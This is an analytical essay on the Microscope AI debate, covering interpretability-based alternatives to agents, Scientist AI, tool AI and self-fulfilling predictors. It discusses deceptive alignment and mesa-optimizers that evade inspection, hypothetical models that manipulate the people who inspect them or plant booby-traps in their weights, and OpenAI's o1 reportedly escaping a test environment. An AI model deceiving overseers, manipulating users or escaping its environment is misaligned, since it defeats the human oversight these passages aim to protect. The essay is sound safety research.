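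The objection is weaker than it first appears, though, because much of what Gwern counts as agency is possible with an ordinary predictive model. A language model can select which words in a passage to focus on, and its developers can automate the choice of training examples, without anyone giving it a goal in the world. But it can't collect new data. How much that matters depends on the subject. A Go program can play millions of games against itself because the rules are known and each game takes little computation. No system can run millions of experiments on patients, so a medical agent would also have to learn mostly from existing records.

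A developer could also train an agent in a simulation, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo, and then study its network without releasing it. This would let the developer learn from the better source, but it would give up the safety advantage that Olah saw in avoiding reinforcement learning.

### Olah's concession and his two conditions

According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive. The post describes two ways they might still matter. The machine learning field could turn away from agents, towards deliberate design and microscopes. Or the field could stay much as it was, but the largest coalition of AI developers could have both very good interpretability tools and a strong lead over the next largest. Such a coalition might be able to "stick with microscopes for quite some time".

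The field would have to turn toward understanding trained models. In the comments, Steven Byrnes distinguished this from understanding why a certain design or training method works well. He expected researchers to pursue the second kind of understanding anyway, because those who have it will outcompete those who don't. Microscopes depend on the first kind, which Byrnes thought wouldn't necessarily come about unless people like Olah worked to make it a priority. Olah replied that many people expect the first kind to lead to the second. That would attract the researchers who had told him they wanted to improve their models, but better models also make better agents. A change in what researchers find interesting also does little to reduce demand from customers, investors and armies, who want agents for the reasons Gwern gives.

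The second condition looks more practical because it doesn't require everyone in the field to change their minds. In Hubinger's post, the coalition would use its lead either to work out how to align agents, so that they reliably do what people want, or to gain "some sort of decisive strategic advantage", meaning a position so strong that its rivals could no longer challenge it. Hubinger doesn't estimate how long the lead would have to last.

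Suppose the coalition could build powerful agents today and its nearest rival will be able to do so in two years. The coalition then has two years to extract what its models know and turn that knowledge into one of the two results. If the extraction takes one year and the rest takes two, it will finish a year late and have to either release agents it doesn't know how to align or watch somebody else do so. Unless good interpretability tools exist at the start, the two years must also cover developing them.

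The lead may also shrink, because the rival can use weaker agents in the meantime. If these double the speed of its research, a two-year lead lasts one year. The coalition might speed up its own work with what it learns from its microscopes, but the gain is limited by how fast its staff can absorb the knowledge. The coalition must also know roughly how far behind the others are, and it has to keep its members from building agents of their own, which each has a reason to do.

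A model of proteins or the economy may teach people a lot without teaching them how to align an agent. For alignment, the most useful things to study might be the networks themselves, with the same tools Olah wanted for auditing. So the time might be useful even if the coalition learned little about the world, because it would be better able to inspect the agents it eventually built. The route through strategic advantage would require something different, such as new technology that somebody builds and uses before rivals catch up. It would also leave one group with enormous power, which not everyone would consider safe.

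The second condition therefore describes a delay, during which microscopes would have to produce something that lets people either build agents safely or prevent others from building them. This role is much smaller than replacing agents, but much easier to defend against Gwern's objection.

### Hubinger's two verdicts

The question of whether a coalition could accept the delay resembles one that Hubinger asked about every proposal in his 2020 survey. He wanted proposals to be competitive as well as safe, because a developer can avoid causing a catastrophe by doing nothing, but that wouldn't prevent one. He divided competitiveness into training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could produce the system without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI for.

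GPT-2 made him fairly optimistic about training powerful predictors, which is half of the job. A microscope also requires someone to get the knowledge out, and he left open how expensive that would be, since it depended on the transparency tools available. He made a related point when he compared reinforcement learning with language modelling: if only reinforcement learning could produce powerful systems, it wouldn't matter that language models were cheaper to train. Gwern's claim about learning would be most damaging here, because it would mean that the predictor, though cheaper, wasn't powerful enough for anyone to want it.

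Hubinger called performance "perhaps the biggest question mark" over microscope AI. People with better understanding would have to be able to do the jobs they would otherwise give to agents. He ruled out work that needs fine motor control or so many small decisions that hiring people to make them would cost too much. He was more hopeful about work that involves a few important decisions, such as a chief executive's. A company can easily afford a human for these, and a human who has learned from a microscope might decide as well as a machine would. Some customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, who may be easier to negotiate with. He added that microscopes might teach people how to build other systems safely, and those systems could then do the remaining work.

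The verdicts differ because one is about training the model and the other is about using it. Training mostly means producing a predictive model, which developers wanted to do anyway, so a microscope requires little extra work at that stage. The performance verdict is about what the owner can do afterwards without letting the model act, and this puts a microscope at a disadvantage because its rivals are valuable for their ability to act.

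Hubinger seems too generous in counting AI research among the high-level, big-picture work that microscopes might support. Choosing a research direction fits that description, but most of the work that follows is writing code, running experiments and fixing whatever broke. This involves many small decisions, which he had just said microscopes can't help with. The example matters because AI research also determines how long a lead lasts.

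The survey does suggest that microscope AI has one advantage over a neighbouring proposal, STEM AI, which would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics so that it never learns about people. Hubinger thought the technology from such a system might be worth more than anything other forms of AI could offer. But he said that STEM AI, unlike the other ten proposals, can't help with alignment, because it is only safe if it doesn't think about people. A microscope doesn't have this restriction, so its owners could use it to study alignment, which is one of the two things the leading coalition is supposed to do with its time.

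### Drexler's alternative

At least one prominent critic, Drexler (2019), disputed the assumption that somebody must build agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that advanced AI need not take the form of an agent with goals of its own. He starts from the observation that research teams produce systems for particular tasks, such as translation or chip design, which he calls services. As AI takes over more of the research, he argues, new services become quicker and cheaper to create, until there is one for nearly every task. He calls the result comprehensive AI services. The collection would be generally intelligent, but no single system in it would have to be.

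In this picture, a general agent that keeps rewriting itself has little to offer, because an existing service can do what a customer wants or a development service can build one that does. Drexler thinks that anyone able to create such an agent could more easily create the services, so the incentive to take the risk is "remarkably small". The services have limited tasks, resources and time. One of his examples is a translation system, which may need to know a great deal about the world but uses that knowledge only to translate.

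He also answers the point about speed. He accepts that fast reactions are so valuable in markets and on battlefields that people may hand tactical decisions over to machines despite the danger. But he argues that competition gives leaders little reason to give up control of strategy, because more is at stake in strategic decisions, speed matters less, and people can evaluate advice before they follow it. Hubinger's distinction between the chief executive and the mass of small decisions is similar.

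Drexler's argument is strongest against the idea that one enormous agent is inevitable. It is weaker against agents in general, which he doesn't really mean to rule out. He expects people to want systems that plan and act in the world, and he counts agents with defined tasks among the services. But a customer might also want the single, general agent that he considers unnecessary. Someone who wants to get rich without thinking about how might rather have one system that finds and takes every opportunity than choose from a catalogue of services.

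Drexler's argument also doesn't show that microscopes would be competitive. His translation service produces translations, and it would be better than an interface for studying a translation network at nearly everything a customer might pay for. If Drexler is right, then Olah was right that nothing forces anyone to build the dangerous kind of agent. But tools and limited agents would win instead, and people would still need a separate reason to build microscopes, such as wanting to understand something.

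### What developers chose

In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues reported in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the leading AI companies were increasingly focusing on generalist agents, systems meant to plan and act on their own across almost every task that people can do. They blamed the prospect of profit, competition between countries, and developers' ability to convince themselves that whatever suits them is right. They cited an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth about ten quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone had invested by then. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of a book that warns about advanced AI, gives a simpler explanation, that agents make business sense and users want them.

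This is roughly what Gwern's economic argument predicted, and what Olah feared. It is weaker evidence on whether agents learn better. According to Bengio and colleagues, general-purpose systems learned mainly by predicting how a text continues and by giving answers that human raters like. Microscope AI relies on the first kind of training. So Hubinger was right that powerful predictors would be affordable, and the companies that wanted agents paid for these predictors. It remains unclear how a well-funded laboratory would have done if it had studied such models and released no agents, because the companies' choice shows only which products they expected to sell.

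*Aren't AIs just tools?* also argues that engineers can't simply decide that a system will remain a docile tool, because training it to be more effective tends to make it more driven. The page cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test. A few striking cases can't show how general this tendency is, but if it is general, developers who set out to build a tool may end up with something like an agent.

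### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed an alternative for developers to build, which they call Scientist AI. It has two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain what people have observed, and an inference machine that uses these theories to answer questions. Both are supposed to account for their uncertainty. When several theories fit the evidence, the system should weight them all by probability instead of picking one.

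In their analysis, an agent has three ingredients: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence, but very little ability to affect the world and no goals. It only outputs its best estimate of a probability given a question and context, so it doesn't choose answers for their effects. In the terminology of the microscope debate it is an oracle, because people mostly use its answers. But like microscope AI, it is meant to give people explanations of the world that they can examine, and its users could ask it to justify each step of an argument.

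The proposal contains a reply to Gwern on learning. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system's probabilities can be used to design experiments without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In the example of the toxic dose, the system only has to report which part of the range is still in doubt. A researcher can see that the middle of that part is the best place to test, and she can run the test and enter the result herself. She gets the answer in ten tests instead of a thousand, and the system never acts. This won't help where the learner needs millions of trials, as AlphaGo did, but many laboratory experiments are slow enough for a person to keep up.

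They concede more on the economic half of the objection. One of the three main uses they propose is as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. When the agent suggests an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause serious harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit that people have set. A non-agentic system of this kind can be sold alongside agents, so it doesn't have to outcompete them. The original Microscope AI proposal included no comparable use, though people could use the same interpretability tools to audit agents.

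The other two uses are to speed up science and to help researchers build still more capable systems safely. All of this was still a research plan in 2025, and getting close to the correct probabilities might take a very large amount of computation. Researchers were still arguing for systems that don't act after Olah's concession in 2019, but the proposal doesn't yet establish that such systems would keep up with agents.

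Olah thought microscopes might become viable if the field changed direction or one coalition got far enough ahead. Bengio and colleagues reverse this order, with a working alternative coming before an agreement. They think only global coordination can end this kind of competition, and they hope that a safe way to get many of the benefits of AI would make countries and companies more willing to agree on rules. This seems more promising than waiting for a coalition with a long lead, since people rarely agree to give up something valuable without a replacement.

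An agreement to slow down could also provide the time that, under Olah's second condition, would come from a lead. If all the leading developers kept to it, none would need to be two years ahead of the others. But they could build agents more slowly and still build nothing else, so the agreement would help microscope AI only if some of them used the extra time to study their models. If they agreed not to build agents at all, they would need a way to check on one another. Bengio and colleagues warn that a bad actor could turn even Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to reach some goal, acting on the answer, and including the results in the next question.

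## Whether a model that is only studied is safe

A developer who gives up agents loses money and speed, so microscope AI is worth having only if it is much safer than the alternatives. Olah explained only briefly why he thought it was much safer, and other people did most of the arguing in the comments under Hubinger's post. One of them, Steven Byrnes, drew on a dispute about tools that had begun seven years earlier.

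### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, an AI safety charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he didn't recommend it. The institute hoped to work out how to give a superhuman agent goals that match what people want. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an agent would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the design. He preferred a system without goals, which would avoid the risk of giving it the wrong ones.

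A tool in Karnofsky's sense shows its user the best-scoring action, whereas an agent would carry it out. It also explains what that action would probably lead to and which others scored well. It has no instructions to achieve a high score in the real world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anybody. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong action first, but that is an ordinary mistake, and the user can inspect the reasoning behind it.

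Some people had objected that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool works from the data it already has. If more data would help, it can output a list of which data and why, and people can decide whether to collect them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered that "summarise this for the user" is a hard problem. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Or a system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when no human can check that the protein will fold as predicted. After taking a dozen such answers on faith, the designers will want the system to give explanations they can understand. It then has to choose among possible explanations by predicting how each would change the user's beliefs. Yudkowsky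 stated the criterion as "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality".

A system can satisfy that criterion by changing reality as well as by changing the belief. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then gives up and dies, which makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

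Yudkowsky allowed that something like Karnofsky's tool might turn out to be the best plan, but he objected that making it safe would take the same specialists as making an agent safe. Karnofsky seems clearly right about Google Maps, because programmers wrote the display by hand and anyone can read a map. For the cancer protein, a hand-written display might show everything without explaining any of it. With Microscope AI, people accept that limitation and do the explaining themselves, as well as building the display.

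### Why a microscope might be safer

Olah preferred microscopes because he thought agents trained by reinforcement learning can go wrong in more ways. Hubinger supports this in a footnote to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, where he says agentic training seems much more likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained on. But a predictive model could be safer than an agent and still be unsafe, and nobody in the thread tried to estimate how large the difference was.

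For the rest of his view, Olah pointed to the commenter Gurkenglas, who had described the difference in terms of incentives. An oracle answers questions, so its designers must somehow give it an incentive to answer usefully. Microscopes, Gurkenglas wrote, "cannot help but understand", since a microscope only takes in a situation and builds an internal model of it, which people then read.

Gurkenglas also thought that a microscope would be useful even if it had the wrong goals. An accurate picture of the world helps a system pursue almost any goal, so a badly aligned system should contain one too, and people could read it without adopting the system's goal. Safety then comes from giving the system as little information as possible about its readers, which makes it harder for the system to design an attack on them. This position is bolder than Olah's because it allows for the system being studied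 to be hostile.

Ofer, another commenter, objected that developers have to train a microscope, and that training gives it an incentive too. A language model, for example, has an incentive to answer the question "what is the next word in the text?" People use a model as a microscope only after training it, so that use can't make the training safe. Ofer concluded that people should use only safe training procedures for microscopes, rather than train arbitrarily capable models and rely on their intended use for safety.

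This is correct but incomplete, because the two incentives differ in an important way. Suppose an oracle chooses its explanation e to get the highest expected score S(e, W(e)), where W(e) is the state of the world after the user has read e. The score depends on e both directly and through W(e), so the oracle can raise it by influencing the world. A language model gets the penalty −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability it gave to x, the next word in a text that somebody has already written. The model can't change x, so it can lower the penalty only by predicting better.

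Byrnes made nearly the same point without the symbols. He thought the important safety feature of a microscope was that it doesn't model the downstream consequences of its outputs, which rules out manipulation and deceit. An agent can't have this feature. A robot, for example, can't vacuum a floor without predicting what its motors will do. Yudkowsky's oracle also lacks it, because it picks its answers for their effect on the user, but Byrnes saw no reason in principle why every oracle had to work that way.

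Byrnes thought that to get this feature, developers must keep the user interface out of the training objective and build it separately. He thought inspecting the model with interpretability tools was about as good an interface as anyone had suggested. He considered it an open question which training procedure would safely produce an intelligent model of the world.

### A computer connected to nothing

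Ofer and Byrnes both considered whether cutting a computer off from the world would help. Ofer thought that training at a large enough scale could be dangerous even on a computer with no connections. Researchers might look at the learned weights and be manipulated by what they find. The system might also find some strange way to use its hardware to affect its surroundings.

Ofer added that an isolated computer might be more dangerous than an agent that openly controls something. Developers notice when a clumsy agent breaks things while it is still weak, but they get no such warning from a model that does nothing visible, so they may keep scaling it up until it is very capable before anything goes wrong. This is a good argument against treating a lack of accidents as evidence of safety, and it applies especially to microscopes because they have so few opportunities to cause small accidents.

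Byrnes half-joked about a more extreme precaution. The developers would bury the computer in a bunker and train the model under homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting them. When training finished, they would cut the power, dig the computer out and inspect the model. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious misaligned system could have left "manipulative booby-traps on its hard drive". Purely predictive training seemed "awfully safe" to him, but he wasn't sure it was. He remained generally optimistic that a safe procedure existed.

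Both scenarios assume that a model already has a goal that manipulating people would serve. Neither Ofer nor Byrnes explained in the thread how training on next-word prediction would produce such a goal, so their examples are better evidence that isolation wouldn't contain a hostile model than that prediction would create one. The examples do rule out defending microscope AI on the grounds that a model that is only studied can't affect the world. It can do so through the people who inspect it, and if somebody has hidden something in the weights for them to find, they will find it during inspection.

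### Predict-O-Matic

A predictor with no hostile purpose can still cause trouble if people react to its predictions. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that makes itself more likely by affecting its surroundings. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, had published a story about this, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", on 15 October 2019, about two weeks before Hubinger's post. It is about a machine trained only to predict accurately. People act on its predictions, so a forecast that shares will rise makes them rise.

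Suppose a machine publishes the probability p that a bank will fail. If p is below one half, depositors stay calm and the bank fails in 5 per cent of cases. If p is one half or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails in 99 per cent of cases. The machine can be perfectly accurate by announcing either 5 per cent or 99 per cent. Mathematicians call these values fixed points, because publishing either one makes the bank fail at that rate.

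The usual penalty, calculated with natural logarithms, averages 0.20 for an announcement of 5 per cent and about 0.06 for an announcement of 99 per cent, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a probable survival. A machine that compared the two would therefore announce 99 per cent and ruin the bank, solely to be more accurate. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists the same danger among the problems with oracles, since simplifying or controlling the world makes questions about it easier to answer. An oracle might also steer its users towards easy, useless questions.

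Ordinary software can do some of this already. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale on credit scores. A low score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes the borrower more likely to become insolvent, as the score predicted. The scoring program doesn't need to represent this effect or aim at it.

Readers of the parable disagreed about whether a realistic predictor would seek out fixed points. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered money for a good argument that it would. He expected the machine to treat itself like any other object, with no special awareness that the predictions it was modelling were its own. He argued that a model doesn't automatically know how it works, just as humans aren't born knowing neuroscience.

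Hubinger disagreed in the comments, arguing that machine learning tends to favour simple models. If the data force a predictor to represent itself, it would hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its picture of the world. A simpler model would use one copy for both, and would then have the self-awareness that John_Maxwell doubted. The two never agreed, partly because John_Maxwell saw no reason why ordinary training data should contain so much about the model.

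Demski thought that a predictor could drift into self-fulfilling answers in either case. He imagined a person who often asks the machine what they will do, and then tends to do whatever it predicts. Each prediction makes the person a little more predictable, the machine learns the pattern, and the predictions that work best as suggestions prevail. Together, the person and the machine carry out an unintended optimization. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a similar process in which operators repeat a question and get a different answer each time, until the machine happens to give one that stays true after they hear it.

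Lukas Finnveden expected training to favour fixed points if a model's predictions affect the data it is later scored on. But he agreed that a model probably wouldn't favour them if developers trained it only on data it couldn't affect and then froze it. A microscope can meet both conditions, because the archive is finished before training starts and nobody needs to publish the model's predictions. The protection would weaken if developers kept updating the model on new text, since that text would include people's reactions to what they had learned from earlier versions.

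### What Hubinger meant by myopia

Hubinger replied to Byrnes that not modelling the consequences of its output was "exactly what I want to get out of myopia". His 2020 survey calls a model myopic if it determines its output by some fixed standard, such as how close the output comes to what a group of human advisers would say, rather than by the output's consequences. A myopic model would have no use for deception, and Hubinger hoped that overseers could verify myopia more easily than they could detect deception directly.

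Demski used "myopic" more loosely in his discussion with John_Maxwell. He said a predictor stops being myopic when it accepts a worse score on one question to get better scores later. The machine in the bank example could be perfectly myopic by that standard, because announcing 99 per cent gives it the best score on the current question. Microscope AI needs Hubinger's definition, which also excludes the bank machine because it would be choosing its answer for the effects that answer would have.

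Training on a fixed archive never rewards a model for the consequences of its predictions, but that doesn't prove the finished model ignores them. A model might have some other goal and predict well during training only because poor predictions would cause the training program to change it. Safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. Such a model's outputs look just like those of an honest predictor.

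### Hubinger's two steps and his verdicts

By May 2020 Hubinger no longer assumed that training wouldn't produce such a model. In the plan his survey describes, developers use tools during training to check that the model isn't performing any optimization, and then use the same tools to learn from it. He assessed the plan's safety under two headings, as he did for all eleven proposals.

Outer alignment concerns whether people would like a model that was really trying to do what the training objective rewards. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces such a model at all. A company that pays its sales staff by the number of contracts signed has an outer alignment problem if signed contracts aren't what it needs, and an inner alignment problem if it hires someone who signs contracts only to get a chance to steal from the company.

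Hubinger thought microscope AI was probably not outer aligned, although its objective, predicting data, seems harmless. He relied on an argument by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, about the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction. The method assigns a weight of 2⁻ⁿ to every computer program that could have produced the data so far, where n is the program's length in bits, so a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. Some fairly short programs might describe whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out that somebody is relying on such predictions, supply correct ones for a long time, and then supply a false one when it matters. A perfect predictor might therefore contain deceptive optimization.

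No computer can run the universal prior, and Hubinger says that practical approximations "could still be completely fine", so this argument alone is not enough to reject microscope AI. But it does show that a model isn't guaranteed to be safe just because it only predicts, since at the extreme the best way to predict may involve something that has goals.

Hubinger's verdict on inner alignment was more mixed. Most proposals are meant to ensure that any optimizer inside the model has the right goal. Microscope AI is meant to avoid having an optimizer at all, and the developers would stop training if they saw one. Hubinger considered this a major benefit because it avoids many of the worst problems of inner alignment, but he also raised two difficulties.

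Optimization and prediction may be hard to tell apart, even in theory. Suppose a model learns to predict the moves in records of grandmaster games. Grandmasters look for good moves, so a model that predicts them well probably has to look for good moves too. Similarly, a model that predicts an economy of profit-seeking firms probably has to look for profitable actions. Hubinger expected any model of the world that can identify the best action for a given agent to run some sort of optimization algorithm. The developers would have to rule out questions about which action is best, find a way to estimate the answers without optimizing, or show that this kind of optimization is safe.

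Ruling them out would make a microscope much less useful, since much of what people want to understand involves other people pursuing goals. The most promising option is probably to allow a search for good chess moves but forbid one that selects the model's own outputs for their effects. This is close to allowing only myopic optimization, which Hubinger offered as an alternative for STEM AI but didn't include in his plan for microscopes. Allowing some searches would make the inspection harder, because the developers would have to establish what each search is for instead of only establishing that there are none, as they had hoped.

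The other difficulty, a practical one, is that a model might begin to optimize, and become deceptive, before the tools can detect it. Elsewhere in the survey, Hubinger doubts that tools would reliably catch a model that is actively trying to fool them. He prefers checks during training to a single inspection at the end because they might catch the problem earlier.

Restarting after a failed check doesn't remove this risk. If 90 of 100 training runs produce a dangerous model, and the check catches nine in ten of those and passes every harmless one, then 9 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones pass. Almost half of the models that pass are dangerous, although the check is right about 91 of the 100. If only 10 of the 100 runs produced a dangerous model, about one in ninety of those that pass would be dangerous. How far anyone can trust the check therefore depends on how often predictive training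 produces dangerous models, which nobody in this debate had measured.

In Hubinger's version, then, microscope AI depends on interpretability for both safety and knowledge. If the interpretability tools are poor, an oracle is risky but still useful, while a microscope gives its owners no knowledge and no assurance that the model is safe, after they have paid to train it.

Tools of middling quality may be the most dangerous. Researchers may need to understand only a few features in a network to learn something about a disease, but to verify that the network performs no optimization, they have to rule it out in every part, including parts they have never looked at. Tools will probably become good enough to extract valuable knowledge well before they are good enough to verify a whole model, and at that stage researchers will be strongly tempted to skip the check.

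### Whether prediction alone produces goals

All of this matters less if predictive training rarely produces goal-directed models. Hubinger's survey gives some reasons to think it could produce them. He suggests that a system could become an agent just by imitating one, such as a human, without any reinforcement learning. In discussing STEM AI, he adds that modelling an agent makes a model more likely to become agentic. On this view, a language model is riskier to use as a microscope than a model of proteins, because it learns from text by people who argue, plan and sometimes deceive.

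But a model that can continue a ruthless politician's diary doesn't necessarily share the politician's ambitions. It could presumably continue a monk's diary too. The goals belong to the characters in the text, and people who use a model only as a microscope never need it to continue a text. Byrnes and Hubinger were worried about a goal that belongs to the model itself and stays the same whichever text it is predicting. The fact that language models can produce goal-directed text doesn't show that they have a goal of this kind.

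The 2025 discussion of agents doesn't separate these possibilities either. OpenAI's o1 had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning as well as predictive training, so its escape from a test environment can't show the effect of predictive training alone. The same problem affects most evidence from commercial systems, which developers train further after the predictive stage. Bengio and colleagues wanted Scientist AI to have essentially the property that Byrnes wanted in a microscope, but they proposed a new design instead of recommending an ordinary language model. That choice suggests some doubt about existing predictors, but it isn't experimental evidence.

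To settle the point, researchers would need to study models at the end of predictive training, before they are rewarded for helpful answers or completed tasks. They could place such a model in an artificial setting where a slightly worse prediction now makes later questions much easier. A model that only predicts should give the accurate answer every time. If the model regularly gives up accuracy to control what comes next, across texts by very different authors, it is probably choosing its outputs for their consequences. The researchers would also have to show that the model understands the setting, since a model that misses the opportunity could answer accurately even if it does choose outputs for their consequences.

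Comparing two groups of models would help to find the cause. One group would learn from a fixed archive, and an otherwise identical group from data that react to its predictions. If only the second group learned to exploit the influence of its predictions, Finnveden's condition would look like a real safeguard. If both groups did, the cause would be prediction itself, or the people whose writing the models had learned to predict.

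A deceptive model might behave well in any test it recognised, so good behaviour alone couldn't show that it was safe. Researchers would have to find the part of the network that searches, work out what it searches for, and check that altering it changes the model's behaviour as they expect. They would then have to repeat this in larger models, because a stronger predictor could have a goal that a small one lacks.

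## Whether insight stays safe once someone acts on it

Even a harmless model is useful only once someone acts on what they learn from it. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger left open whether a person or a machine would act on that knowledge, and the plan's safety depends heavily on which it is.

### What a hospital could do with a finding

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of all its surgical patients. A researcher finds a feature in the model that responds to a slight fall in blood pressure together with a slow rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The feature activates about two days before many patients' kidneys fail, and no doctor had thought to look for that combination of signs.

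If the hospital files the finding away, it can neither hurt nor help anyone. Safety alone is therefore a poor argument for microscope AI, because a useless tool can also be safe.

The hospital could instead give the pattern to a program that monitors every patient's readings and adjusts their drugs. The program would need control of the infusion pumps and a target, such as keeping each patient's predicted risk of kidney failure below two per cent. It would then have a model of how patients' bodies work, a goal, and a way to pursue it, so the hospital would have built an agent even though it avoided training one. Hubinger's post does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the automated route that the post allows and from the meaning of "agent".

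The danger depends on the program. A fixed rule that reduces one drug whenever the pattern appears is not much more dangerous than a thermostat. Its designers wrote the goal themselves and can read every step, so they needn't fear that it learned a hidden goal in training, as they might with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. But they may have written the wrong goal. A program allowed to choose treatments could lower the predicted risk by giving patients so much fluid that it dilutes the creatinine in their blood, without helping their kidneys.

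The remaining option is to tell the doctors. Monitors that take a reading every minute from each of thirty patients produce 43,200 readings a day, so the doctors can't check them all as the program does. They can use the finding only for slower decisions, such as whether to stop giving a certain painkiller before surgery. Gwern and Hubinger both recognized this limit, Gwern in his argument about delay and Hubinger in his remark that microscopes suit small numbers of important decisions. Steven Byrnes noticed a possible way around it. He wrote that people who expect brain-computer interfaces to help with AI safety seem to be counting on something vaguely like microscope AI, though he hadn't found any detailed discussion of the idea.

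People may also judge badly or mean harm. A doctor could trust the pattern too much, and an insurer could use it to turn patients away. A safe model does not prevent either, though any medical discovery carries the same risks.

### From looking to planning

Acting on a prediction is risky even for a careful doctor, because she needs to know what a treatment causes and a predictive model learns only correlations. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who are already very ill. In the records, 30 per cent of the patients who got the drug died, against 10 per cent of the others. A good predictive model will associate the drug with death. But if half of the very ill patients would have died without the drug, more patients would die if a hospital withdrew it because of this association.

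Byrnes wanted microscopes to deal with this. Commenting on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he hoped that Olah and his colleagues would extract not only features but also the causal relationships people need in order to plan or to work out what would happen if they acted differently. Hubinger replied that the Clarity team was definitely working on such things. The hope is reasonable, but a model that has only seen records may not contain those causal relationships.

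Byrnes also imagined an interface that could "search through causal pathways to get desired consequences". With an ordinary microscope, the doctor thinks of a treatment a and uses what she has learned from the model to estimate P(recovery | a), the probability that a patient who gets a will recover. With his interface, she names recovery as the outcome she wants, and a program searches for the treatment or combination of treatments that makes it most likely. If there are twenty treatments that can be combined freely, the program has 2²⁰ possibilities to compare, or about a million. The program is a planner that does what Karnofsky's tool does, and someone only has to connect its top result to the pumps to make it an agent.

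A search also makes the model's mistakes matter more. Suppose the model greatly overestimates how well one combination in ten thousand will work. A doctor who thinks of five treatments and looks into each will almost never come across one of these. The program compares all one million combinations, including about a hundred that the model overestimates, and will put those at the top of the list.

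Byrnes valued microscope AI most for not modelling the consequences of its own outputs. A program that searches over drugs can keep that property, because it evaluates treatments without modelling how the doctor will react to the display. It loses the property if its options include things to say to the patient, since it would then be choosing words for their effect on someone. Adding "counselling" to the list of treatments could be enough to cause this.

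### When the insight is about AI

Some knowledge, unlike knowledge about kidneys, would help people build a stronger AI system. Gurkenglas, who thought a microscope could be useful even with the wrong goals, suggested finding the simplest abstract game that only a general intelligence could solve. His tentative example was Nomic, in which players move by changing the rules. People would create an AI to solve the game "just to learn about AI design" from the optimizers it produced inside itself.

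An AI that knows only Nomic can't easily tailor an attack to human beings. Gurkenglas also wanted the program that summarised the findings to look at the AI from a randomly chosen perspective, so that the AI couldn't tailor an attack to that program either. Byrnes answered that limiting the AI's knowledge this way might be safer but would make it dramatically less useful, since it wouldn't understand the cause of Alzheimer's. It might also learn a fair amount about the world by observing its own algorithm.

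His complaint about usefulness holds for medicine. But the system's owners would still learn from it how to build a general intelligence, which is about the most consequential thing they could learn. Hiding the world from a model makes the model safer to study, but most of what people can then learn from it is how to build more AI.

Findings about existing models carry a smaller version of the same risk. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, warn that if researchers publish the mechanism by which a model refuses dangerous requests, attackers can write requests that don't trigger it. They recommend care over what to publish but don't think the risk justifies restricting the research.

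### The dispute over capabilities

Olah's answer to the worry that interpretability would speed up AI was that any speedup would come with a safety benefit. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, interpretability would speed up progress if people who understand their models can design better ones than automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs and keeps the best. The field would then also move to deliberate design, which should help a great deal with safety. If understanding doesn't give people that advantage, interpretability loses this benefit but doesn't speed up AI in this way either.

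Raymond Arnold called the argument clever and said its cleverness made him cautious. He worried that partial understanding could be worse than none, which would be the case if moderately well-understood designs could reach general intelligence but opaque methods could not. Hubinger doubted this, because evolution produced general intelligence by blind search. He preferred to think of many paths to AGI, some shorter and some safer than others. He thought transparency research opens new, safer paths, and that even if these are also shorter, it is a win if people in a hurry take a safer one.

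Suppose the fastest existing route takes ten years and has a 20 per cent chance of ending well, and interpretability opens another that takes eight years and has a 50 per cent chance. Hubinger would presumably welcome the new route. Someone who expects safety researchers to raise the 20 per cent if given the two extra years might not. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much safety research can achieve without better tools for looking inside models.

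Rohin Shah objected that Arnold's worry depends on two extra assumptions: that there is a range in which people can build capable systems but not safe ones, and that the field is about to enter it. Shah said he penalises an argument heavily for each such assumption. He added that if the dangerous range comes before the safe one, the worry proves too much, because it implies that ordinary progress would always end in disaster. The best plan would then be to race through the range, or to study AI in secret until one knew how to make it safe.

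Shah's rule is a sensible default, but it is a weak reply to someone with particular reasons to think the range exists. Working in secret isn't absurd either, at least for a few findings. Shah said his outlook depends on AI improving gradually, and that he wouldn't trust it if AI improved suddenly.

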